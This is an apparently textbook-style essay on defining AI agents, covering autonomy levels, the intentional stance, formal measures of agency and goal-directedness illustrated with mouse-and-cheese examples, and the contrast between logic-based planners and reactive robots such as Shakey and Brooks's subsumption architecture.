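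Premise 3 can also be challenged because of the word "only". A robot might repair itself and pay for its spare parts and electricity out of its delivery fees. If it delivered badly, it would eventually fall apart, so its norms would depend partly on its own organisation, even though an engineer had designed it that way. The argument therefore counts against most artificial agents built today, but leaves open whether a designed system could become a full agent. Barandiaran and colleagues hope that researchers will synthesise agents. They also accept that their definition won't fit every legitimate use of the word "agent", and a company that wants its parcels delivered has little reason to care whether the robot maintains itself.

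### Design objectives and delegated objectives

Wooldridge defines an agent as acting autonomously to meet its design objectives, but how can it be autonomous if somebody else set those objectives? The answer depends on which sense of autonomy is meant. Jennings and Wooldridge mean only that the agent acts without intervention, so there is no conflict. The company decides that the parcels must arrive and the robot decides how to get them there, which gives the robot what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy. If autonomy means generating one's own goals, Wooldridge's definition comes close to contradicting itself. It can avoid this only if the design objectives are treated as motivations, as Luck and d'Inverno do with the tyre-fitting robot.

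Wooldridge's later wording, "delegated objectives", shifts attention from the makers to the user, and the two may want different things. The makers build the robot to deliver parcels and not hit anyone, and a user then tells it to take a parcel to number 12 by noon. Suppose it can arrive on time only by driving faster than its makers allow. Refusing meets its objectives under the older wording but looks like failure under the newer one, unless we count the speed limit as something the makers delegated too.

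Under the newer wording, the agent still has no goals of its own. Wooldridge and colleagues' slides describe giving an agent a high-level goal and leaving the rest to a control mechanism that follows "some built-in theory of rational agency". The goal comes from the user, and the designer still builds in the disposition to pursue it.

A delegated task may still leave the agent more to decide. Jennings and Wooldridge want software that can start from a "vague and imprecise specification", work out how best to solve the problem and solve it without constant guidance. People now give language-model agents many tasks specified this loosely, whether or not those agents also have goals of their own.

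### Levels and dimensions

More recent authors grade autonomy, and they disagree about what to grade. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three options: the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role towards the user, and the user's role towards the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, choose the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and distinguish five levels. Their own example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, but the levels carry over to a delivery robot:

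| Level | The user's role | A delivery robot at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the round and directs the robot, which may suggest a route |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan the round together, and the user can take over the steering at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The robot plans and drives the round, and asks which parcels matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The robot asks only for permission in specified risky cases, such as crossing a main road |
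| 5 | Observer | The robot does everything, and the user can only watch |

The labels are easy to confuse with those of an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role, such as consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities. Engineers could run the same robot at any of the five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify how an agent behaves, so that other developers know what to expect from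 it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to assess the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

The scale measures independence but not where goals come from. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so even a level 5 agent starts from someone else's goal. An agent that generated all its own goals would have no user in this sense, and its place on the scale is unclear.

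Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine their gradings of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality into an "agentic profile", and use these profiles to compare the governance problems that different kinds of agent raise. The delivery robot would probably rate high on autonomy and low on generality, while a general-purpose assistant that needs approval for every step would probably rate low on autonomy and high on generality. A single score couldn't show that difference, and the two need different precautions, since nobody is standing by when the robot meets a child on the pavement. But goal complexity only covers how complicated an agent's goals are, so a robot could rate high on all four dimensions and still work entirely for the company.

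## Is agency a property of a system or a way of describing it?

Most of the definitions so far treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, so the task is to find the right test. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" leaves open the possibility that agency depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the system. If so, the arguments over thermostats and payroll programs are partly about which descriptions are worth using.

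### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. Realists think it is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person that observers can often guess correctly. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent.

Dennett approaches the question through the ways people predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the "physical stance" towards a chess computer predicts its moves from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the "design stance" assumes that it works as its makers intended. Someone who takes the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent that wants to win and has beliefs about the board, and so expects it to make a good move. A human opponent has little choice but to take the intentional stance, because following the machine's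 calculations by hand would take far too long.

We can choose whether to describe a system as an agent, but our choice doesn't determine whether that description predicts its behavior correctly. A passage by Dennett, quoted on Lancaster University's course page *The intentional stance*, describes patterns in human affairs that survive physical disturbances and that we pick out by talking about beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a woman tells her husband on the phone that she will be home by seven. She may drive, or take the train because the car won't start, and a physicist would have to track each route separately. Her husband can predict where she will be at seven from what she wants, without knowing how she will travel.

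McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, extended this way of talking to thermostats, partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy. His thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

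Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, since its mechanism is so simple. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) makes the same point with an even simpler device, describing a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is coherent, but it gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical one.

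Shoham defines an agent as anything whose state we view as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, and concludes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". But the programmer can't apply these words at random. There must be a precise theory of what "belief" means, the component must obey it, and the theory must be of real use. For example, engineers who design networks already reason that one processor "does not know" that the network is back up. A formal logic of knowledge let them prove properties of such networks that would have been very cumbersome to state in terms of processor states.

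An agent description is therefore always available, and it is useful when it predicts better than a mechanical one. "Better" has to include "with less computation", since a complete mechanical description would predict at least as well if anyone had time to use it. McCarthy imagines robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Even a robot that knew the rules and the starting position completely couldn't predict its rivals by simulation, because the simulation would run slower than the world, so it would have to work out what they wanted.

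*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a stricter requirement, that an intentional description should tell us something new by unifying behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all these cases share and other behaviour lacks. A single thermostat seems to fail this test, because one switch explains everything it does. But McCarthy points out that across all possible thermostats, the beliefs we ascribe to them vary less than their mechanisms do, so the answer may depend on whether we are explaining one thermostat or the whole class.

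### Goal or mechanism?

Researchers have since tried to measure how much it helps to describe a system as an agent. Their methods are easiest to compare on a small example, in which a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of three squares, with cheese at one end. Each trial ends after the mouse takes one step left or right. Over ten trials, the cheese is at each end five times.

We can now compare three different mice in the corridor. A clockwork mouse always steps right. A wired mouse has a smell sensor and a fixed circuit that turns it towards the cheese. A live mouse has learned to step towards the smell and could learn to do something else. The wired and live mice behave identically and get the cheese every time, while the clockwork mouse gets it five times.

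Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of whatever the system did. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" acts to maximise some function, which represents its goal. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs. $M_g$ is the probability of those outputs averaged over a set of possible goals, allowing for mistakes, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over a set of input-output rules. An explanation that could have fitted many other behaviours scores lower, because its probability is spread over all of them.

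Suppose that the only goal on the list is getting the cheese, and that a device can respond only to which side the cheese is on. If every error rate is equally likely in advance, the agent explanation gives the live mouse's ten correct steps a probability of $1/11$. A device needs two separate rules, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. Each rule gives its five identical steps a probability of $1/6$, so together they give $1/36$. The probability that the live mouse is an agent is then

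$$\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 1/36} = \frac{36}{47} \approx 0.77$$

and after a hundred trials it would be about 0.96. The wired mouse gets the same figures, since it took the same steps. For the clockwork mouse, the device explanation still gives $1/36$, but the agent explanation has to account for five successes and five failures in a particular order and gives only $1/2772$. The probability that it is an agent comes to about 1 per cent.

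Orseau and colleagues ran their own tests on a larger grid, where a triangle could move towards any of four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, it was classified as a device. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. In another test, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The results favoured a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals, and then they strongly favoured an agent.

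On this account, a system can count as an agent without planning. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only a short phrase, "it wants to win at Go". Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between agent and device, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near the target", are about equally simple.

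### Changing what actions do

These probabilities rest entirely on what the system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that behavior alone can make an accident look like a purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

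Their example also has a mouse in a three-square corridor, but the floor is icy and the mouse can't see the cheese. It goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Left is now the better choice, and an agent will switch to it. Changing $p$ to 0.25 instead, so that the mouse usually slips, should have the same effect.

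Kenton and colleagues make this a general procedure by drawing a causal graph with two layers. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and whether it gets the cheese, $U$, with arrows $D \to X \to U$. Each also has a "mechanism" variable, written $\tilde{D}$, $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$, for the rule that produces it. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the others change. If the mouse's rule changes when the ice changes, there is an arrow $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$. If the mouse's rule changes when the cheese moves, there is an arrow $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$.

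Further interventions separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the cheese turns up equally often wherever the mouse goes, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. The mouse's position was therefore only a means, and the procedure labels the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can learn about each change the experimenter makes.

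We could run this test in the first corridor by putting a conveyor under the floor, so that stepping left or right carries the mouse the opposite way. The wired mouse misses the cheese every time, and the clockwork mouse keeps stepping right. The live mouse is the only agent of the three, because after missing the cheese for a while it learns to step away from the smell.

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, a policy learned through trial and reward and then frozen generally isn't an agent on its own, but the system that includes its training is. This result is slightly awkward, since most people who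 ask whether a thermostat is an agent mean the device alone, but it traces much of a simple system's apparent purpose to the process that created it.

### A score for goal-directedness

Two of the same researchers later wanted a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how well a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, predicts what it does. For each level of success that is possible, they find the policy that reaches exactly that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour and measure its advantage over guessing:

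$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\pi^{*}$ ranges over the partly random policies. $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for decision $D$, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. Because the comparison includes policies at every level of success, an incompetent system can still score above zero.

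For a mouse that steps towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor gives that step a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Guessing gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. The wired mouse and the live mouse always step towards the cheese and score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The clockwork mouse scores 0 because assuming that it wants cheese predicts its steps no better than guessing.

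A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The wired mouse therefore keeps its perfect score on the conveyor, where it never gets any cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead score such cases negatively. Xu and Rivera take a related approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They generate policies in two ways, one more goal-directed than the other, and measure how much more likely a given policy is under the more goal-directed one.

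| Measure | Clockwork mouse | Wired mouse | Live mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being an agent, after ten trials | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Learns a new policy on the conveyor | No | No | Yes |
| Goal-directedness towards cheese (maximum 0.69) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

People disagree about the wired mouse because its behaviour in the ordinary corridor fits the goal of getting cheese perfectly, but that goal no longer predicts its success once its actions have different effects. The difference can be ignored when predicting the mouse only in that corridor, but finding out what it will do after a change in the world requires Kenton and colleagues' test, which involves experiments that may be impractical on a large system.

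The clockwork mouse shows how much the measures depend on the situation. If the cheese were always on the right, ten steps to the right would have a probability of $1/11$ under both explanations, so Orseau and colleagues' method would leave the odds even. The goal-directedness score would rise from 0 to 0.69, although the mouse would be the same and still wouldn't adapt on the conveyor.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the cheese is back at alternate ends, and the observer adds "reach the right-hand end" to the list, treating it as just as likely in advance as "get the cheese". The probability that the clockwork mouse is an agent then rises from 1 to 62 per cent. The mouse's goal-directedness towards its own position is also at the maximum of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy can get a perfect score with respect to its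 own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it outputs would tell us little.

Kenton and colleagues' test also depends on the experimenter's choices. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model and records only where the mouse ends up, the procedure will label the mouse's position as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test requires someone to say which variables are mechanisms, but does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that essentially the same mouse problem contains an agent only when it is drawn with mechanism variables.

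### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn this kind of difficulty into a general claim. They start from four conditions adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account of agency includes norms that a system generates itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
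2. Where its boundary lies depends on a choice.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we choose.
4. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on a chosen principle for ruling out trivial ones.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we choose to count.
6. Therefore, whether a system has agency depends on these four choices, which together make up a reference frame.

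For premise 2, Abel and colleagues borrow physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could count an entire neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the rest belonging to the environment. Jiang had earlier shown that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Kenton and colleagues also had a boundary problem when they modelled a person and a robot that shared one goal, because their procedure treated the two as a single agent.

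Barandiaran and colleagues would reject premise 2 for living cells, which define their own boundaries. By contrast, Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. Abel and colleagues say their own argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

Premise 3 relies on work by Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. A bird flapping its wings is clearly the source of its movement, and a wall collapsing under a wrecking ball clearly isn't. In less clear cases, an agent may appear under one reasonable set of variables but not another, as when the mouse problem is modelled with and without mechanisms.

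The case for premise 4 is probably the strongest. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't rule these out. In inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer a system's rewards from its behaviour, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. To choose between the possible goals, we need a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour itself, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

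The wired mouse illustrates premise 5. It steps left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, so in one sense it adapts on every trial, but in another it never does, because it always applies the same rule. Abel and colleagues hold that any policy can count as adaptive or not in this way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, although Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof, and even a mathematical definition of a frame, to future work. Their description of these choices as arbitrary is doubtful, because a verdict can depend on a choice even when some choices are better than others. We have reason to reject a frame that gives the rock a goal, for example, because it predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict more simply. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that frames might be selected for their predictive or explanatory power, which would bring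 the argument back to Dennett's view.

### Relative and still objective

The best reply is that agency is relative to a frame but not subjective. Speed is relative in the same way. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are objectively correct. Similarly, once we have specified the corridor, the variables and the changes that count, anyone can put the live mouse on the conveyor and see whether it adapts.

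McCarthy distinguished questions inside an approximate theory from the question of whether to accept the theory. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One blames straight knees, and the other blames weight on the wrong ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that it was the knees. The film settles their disagreement because both accept the same theory of skiing, even though neither could derive that theory from physics.

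Abel and colleagues could agree with all of this, because they claim only that agency is relative to a frame. But the comparison with speed also has a limit, because nobody has worked out general rules for converting judgments of agency between frames. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Two people who judge agency from different frames may have no way to compare their verdicts.

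Three results proved by MacDermott and colleagues remove only part of the freedom that Abel and colleagues describe, because all three take the causal model as given. First, rescaling a utility function leaves the goal-directedness score unchanged, so it makes no difference whether we value the cheese at 1 or 100. Second, a system always scores zero for outcomes that its decisions can't affect, so no utility function will make the mouse goal-directed towards yesterday's weather. Third, if a decision can influence a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one.

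Richer behaviour may remove more of the ambiguity. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A coded message could have several solutions, but in practice people almost never find two good ones unless the message is very short. The clockwork mouse's ten steps in a corridor are like a very short message, which is why adding one more goal could change the verdict on it so much. McCarthy argues that if people's behaviour allowed as many interpretations, we would notice hopeless ambiguities in our beliefs about our acquaintances. However, the comparison works only if we already prefer consistent and simple ascriptions, because a reward of zero fits a lifetime of behaviour as easily as it fits ten steps.

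The choice of what to include in a frame can have practical consequences. Systems that recommend online content may learn to push people towards extreme views, because the clicks of people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. They judged from a causal diagram that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on how engineers build the user model. If engineers train it on past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predicted clicks, and through them the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The difference between user models appears only when the mechanisms are added to the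 original diagram.

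## Should an agent reason about the world or simply react to it?

Anyone who builds an agent has to decide how it will choose its actions. For the first few decades of artificial intelligence, the usual approach was to describe the world to the agent in symbols and have it work out the best action from that description before acting.

The best-known early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI, a research institute in California, built in the late 1960s. Shakey moved between rooms and pushed blocks. Its planning program, STRIPS, described each action by what had to be true beforehand, what the action made true and what it made false. To push a block into the next room, for example, the robot had to be beside the block, and afterwards the block was in the next room and no longer in the first. STRIPS searched for a series of actions that would turn the current description of the world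 into one where the goal was true. It treated anything not listed in an action's effects as unchanged, which is reasonable as long as nobody else is moving the blocks.

Almost nobody changed anything around the robot Shakey while it worked. According to the MIT roboticist Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, the exception was a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey didn't perceive the move itself, and might find out later only if the block mattered to its current task. Brooks calls the general method sense-model-plan-act, in which the robot senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, and plans using only the model. Shakey and its successors used the most powerful computers available, in specially prepared rooms, and were still extremely slow, mainly because perception and modelling took so long. One of them, the CART at Stanford,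 lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun. Researchers seem to have assumed that they could solve the static case first and move on to dynamic environments later, but nobody extended any of these early systems to dynamic environments.

### Choosing actions by proof

Wooldridge describes an agent that takes this approach to its limit and chooses every action by logical proof. Its internal state is a database of statements, $\Delta$, such as $Open(valve221)$. These play the role of beliefs, and they can be false if a sensor is faulty or the information is out of date. The designer also supplies a set of deduction rules, $\rho$, written so that if the agent can prove the formula $Do(a)$, then $a$ is the best action. The agent takes each possible action in turn and tries to establish

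$$\Delta \vdash_\rho Do(a)$$

which means that $Do(a)$ follows from the database by the rules. It performs the first action for which it succeeds. If there is none, it looks for an action that the rules don't forbid, meaning one for which it can't prove $\neg Do(a)$. If that fails too, it does nothing.

Wooldridge's example is a robot that cleans a room of 3 × 3 squares. It starts in the corner square $(0,0)$, facing north. Its only percept is whether there is dirt beneath it, and it can suck up dirt, move forward one square or turn right by 90 degrees. Its first five rules are

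$$\begin{aligned}
In(x,y) \wedge Dirt(x,y) &\rightarrow Do(suck) \\
In(0,0) \wedge Facing(north) \wedge \neg Dirt(0,0) &\rightarrow Do(forward) \\
In(0,1) \wedge Facing(north) \wedge \neg Dirt(0,1) &\rightarrow Do(forward) \\
In(0,2) \wedge Facing(north) \wedge \neg Dirt(0,2) &\rightarrow Do(turn) \\
In(0,2) \wedge Facing(east) &\rightarrow Do(forward)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose only $(0,1)$ is dirty. The robot proves $Do(forward)$ and moves. It then deletes its old position from the database and adds $In(0,1)$ and $Dirt(0,1)$, from which it proves $Do(suck)$. After removing the dirt, it moves to $(0,2)$, turns east and enters the second column. It uses further rules to go down that column, up the third and back to the start.

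This is a clumsy way to write down a simple route. The robot can only turn right, so at the bottom of the second column it needs three turns to go from facing south to facing east, and each turn needs its own rule. Rules like these can also easily depend on the world staying still. The last rule above doesn't check for dirt, which does no harm in a static room because the robot has cleaned the square before turning. But if someone spills sugar on the square during the turn, the robot can prove both $Do(suck)$ and $Do(forward)$, and it does whichever the program tries first.

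### Calculative rationality

A more general problem is that proofs take time. Suppose the agent starts reasoning at time $t_1$ from a database that describes the world correctly, and at $t_2$ it proves $Do(a)$. The proof shows that $a$ was the best action at $t_1$. An agent has "calculative rationality" if it always suggests an action that was optimal when it began to decide. Wooldridge points out that this is not enough when the environment changes faster than the agent can decide.

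For example, suppose the cleaning robot has an extra rule that the square ahead must be empty before it moves, and each proof takes four seconds. At $t_1 = 0$ the robot is in $(0,1)$, the floor beneath it is clean and $(0,2)$ is empty, so moving forward is the best action. Three seconds later, a cat lies down in $(0,2)$. At $t_2 = 4$ the robot finishes a valid proof that moving forward was the best action at $t_1$, so it moves forward and hits the cat.

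The robot could look again before moving, but if it finds the cat there, it has to start another proof, and the world may change during that one too. Suppose relevant changes happen at random, once every ten seconds on average. The probability that nothing relevant changes during a decision lasting $d$ seconds is then $e^{-d/10}$. If the robot checks at the end of each proof and starts again whenever something has changed, it needs $d \, e^{d/10}$ seconds on average to reach a decision that is still up to date:

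| Time per proof | Chance that the result is still up to date | Average time to an up-to-date decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 67% | 6 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 0.25% | Nearly 7 hours |

So a proof that takes fifteen times as long can be thousands of times worse in practice. If the agent uses full first-order logic with sound and complete rules, its search for a proof may never end.

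Designers can reduce the problem by using a weaker logic, although Wooldridge thinks this gives up the approach's greatest advantage, its simple and clear meaning. They can also have the agent commit to a plan so that it doesn't deliberate before every step. Or they can do the reasoning in advance. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's "situated automata", the designer specifies the agent in logic, and a compiler turns the specification into a simple circuit that does no theorem proving while it runs.

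None of these remedies gives the agent its symbols. Turning a camera image into statements like $Dirt(0,1)$ was still essentially an open problem when Wooldridge wrote, and so was reasoning about how a complex situation changes over time. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, partly because experiments with software are cheaper and easier. Working in software also largely avoids the problem of turning images into symbols, since a list of files already consists of symbols.

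### The rock collectors

In the mid-1980s, Brooks and others abandoned this approach. Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, builds an agent from simple behaviours that connect sensors to actions without symbolic reasoning.

The standard illustration comes from Steels, in *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*. Several robots have to collect samples of a precious rock on a distant planet. Nobody knows where the rocks are, except that they tend to lie in clusters, and hills and valleys prevent the robots from exchanging messages. Steels considered logic-based agents "entirely unrealistic" for this job. His robots rely on two simple aids instead. Their mothership transmits a radio signal that weakens with distance, so a robot can get home by moving towards stronger signal, or "up the gradient". Each robot also carries radioactive crumbs, which it can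 drop for other robots to detect. In Wooldridge's adaptation, each robot follows these rules:

| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It detects an obstacle | Change direction |
| 2 | It is carrying samples and is at the base | Drop the samples |
| 3 | It is carrying samples and is not at the base | Drop two crumbs and travel up the gradient |
| 4 | It detects a sample | Pick the sample up |
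| 5 | It senses crumbs | Pick up one crumb and travel down the gradient |
| 6 | Always true | Move randomly |

When several conditions are true at once, the robot obeys the rule with the highest priority, so the order of the rules matters. If rule 5 came before rule 3, a robot carrying a rock home would sense the crumbs of an existing trail, turn round and take the rock back where it came from.

Together, the rules produce cooperation that no single rule describes. A robot that finds rocks by chance leaves a trail on its way home, and any robot that comes across the trail follows it out to the rocks. Suppose each robot carries one rock per trip and they all follow exactly the same path. The first leaves two crumbs at every point. Each later robot takes one on the way out and leaves two on the way back, so after $k$ successful trips there are $k + 1$ crumbs at every point. Once the rocks are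 gone, each robot that follows the trail takes one crumb from every point and leaves none. A cluster of 50 rocks would therefore leave a trail that takes 51 wasted trips to clear, so Wooldridge's statement that a few fruitless trips remove the trail is true only of small clusters. Even so, Steels found that the scheme was close to optimal in many situations. It also needs very little computing power, and losing one robot hardly affects the rest.

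Choosing an action is fast as well. In Wooldridge's formal version, a behaviour is a pair $(c, a)$, where $c$ is a set of percepts and $a$ is an action. Given the current percept $p$ and the set of behaviours $R$, the agent first finds the behaviours whose conditions are met:

$$fired = \{(c,a) \in R : p \in c\}$$

It then performs the action of the behaviour in this set that no other outranks. Let $n$ be the number of behaviours or the number of percepts, whichever is larger. Comparing $p$ with every condition takes at most $n^2$ steps, because there are at most $n$ conditions with at most $n$ percepts in each. Comparing the behaviours in $fired$ with one another takes at most about $n^2$ more, so the total grows no faster than the square of $n$, written $O(n^2)$. Ranking the six rules above takes at most 30 comparisons, and a program that went down the list and stopped at the first match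 would check at most six conditions. Engineers can also build the rules into a circuit that takes the same few nanoseconds every time, so the gap between $t_1$ and $t_2$ almost disappears.

### How Brooks wired his robot

In this version, lower layers always override higher ones, so avoiding obstacles, the lowest layer, takes priority over everything else. Wooldridge acknowledges that he has simplified Brooks's design. In Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the higher layers override the lower ones.

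Each layer in the original is a network of small modules joined by wires. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. It can also store some data. The modules run at their own pace with no central control, and a message can get lost if a newer one arrives before the receiving module has read it. Brooks builds the lowest layer, tests it thoroughly and never changes it again. He then adds the next layer, whose wires can interfere with the existing ones. They can *inhibit* a module's output by blocking its messages for a set time, or *suppress* a module's input by replacing the usual messages with new ones for a set time.

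Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. It treats each object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds these forces up. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to move away, while the Collide module stops the robot if something is directly ahead. Level 1 makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, one module picks a new heading, and another, Avoid, uses the same forces to bend that heading away from obstacles. Avoid's commands suppress Runaway's. Level 2 looks for a corridor of free space and steers the robot along it, suppressing the random headings but still sending its own headings through Avoid.

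The robot therefore still avoids obstacles when a higher layer controls it, but by adjusting its course towards a goal. It squeezed between closely spaced objects to reach a place it had selected. A robot that always changed direction when it detected an obstacle might never get through such a gap.

This design also offers an answer to calculative rationality. The lower layers keep running, so if a higher layer doesn't produce a command in time, the robot still does something sensible, if less ambitious. With only level 0 running, Brooks's robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With level 2 added, it made detours around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination. When a sonar error gave it a goal behind a wall, it stopped, and a module that detects idleness started a search for another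 corridor. These results are encouraging, but the robot had spent only a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room, and Brooks admits that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly".

### The case against internal models

In 1986, Brooks still expected robots to need maps, and his list of levels for future robots also included reasoning about identifiable objects and making plans to change the world. He soon took a harder position in *Intelligence without representation*, rejecting traditional symbolic models of the world and any explicit representation of goals inside the machine.

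Brooks argues that an agent can't obtain a complete model of its surroundings and can act competently without one, because it can look at the world whenever it needs a fact. A fact obtained this way is current, whereas a database can be out of date. He also notes that evolution took far longer to perfect perception and movement in a changing world than to add the activities people usually call intelligent. He infers that the older abilities are a necessary basis for the newer ones, and that researchers should start with simpler animals.

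Agre and Chapman added that most of what people do all day is routine and involves little problem-solving. In 1987 they described Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees that chase it. Pengi represents things by their part in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", instead of naming each bee and tracking them all on a map. It responds to what is on the screen at that moment. If a different bee takes up the chase, the same response applies without any change to a database. Brooks reports that Agre and Chapman's agents needed only simple logic circuits and a little timing circuitry.

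Brooks's own group took this approach furthest with Herbert, a robot that wandered around looking for soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. Its designer, Jonathan Connell, allowed it no memory longer than three seconds and no communication between its behaviours. When Herbert's laser found a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and moved the arm when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any signal that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. It found its way home by following one set of navigation rules when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, switching between them based on the distance between its fingers.

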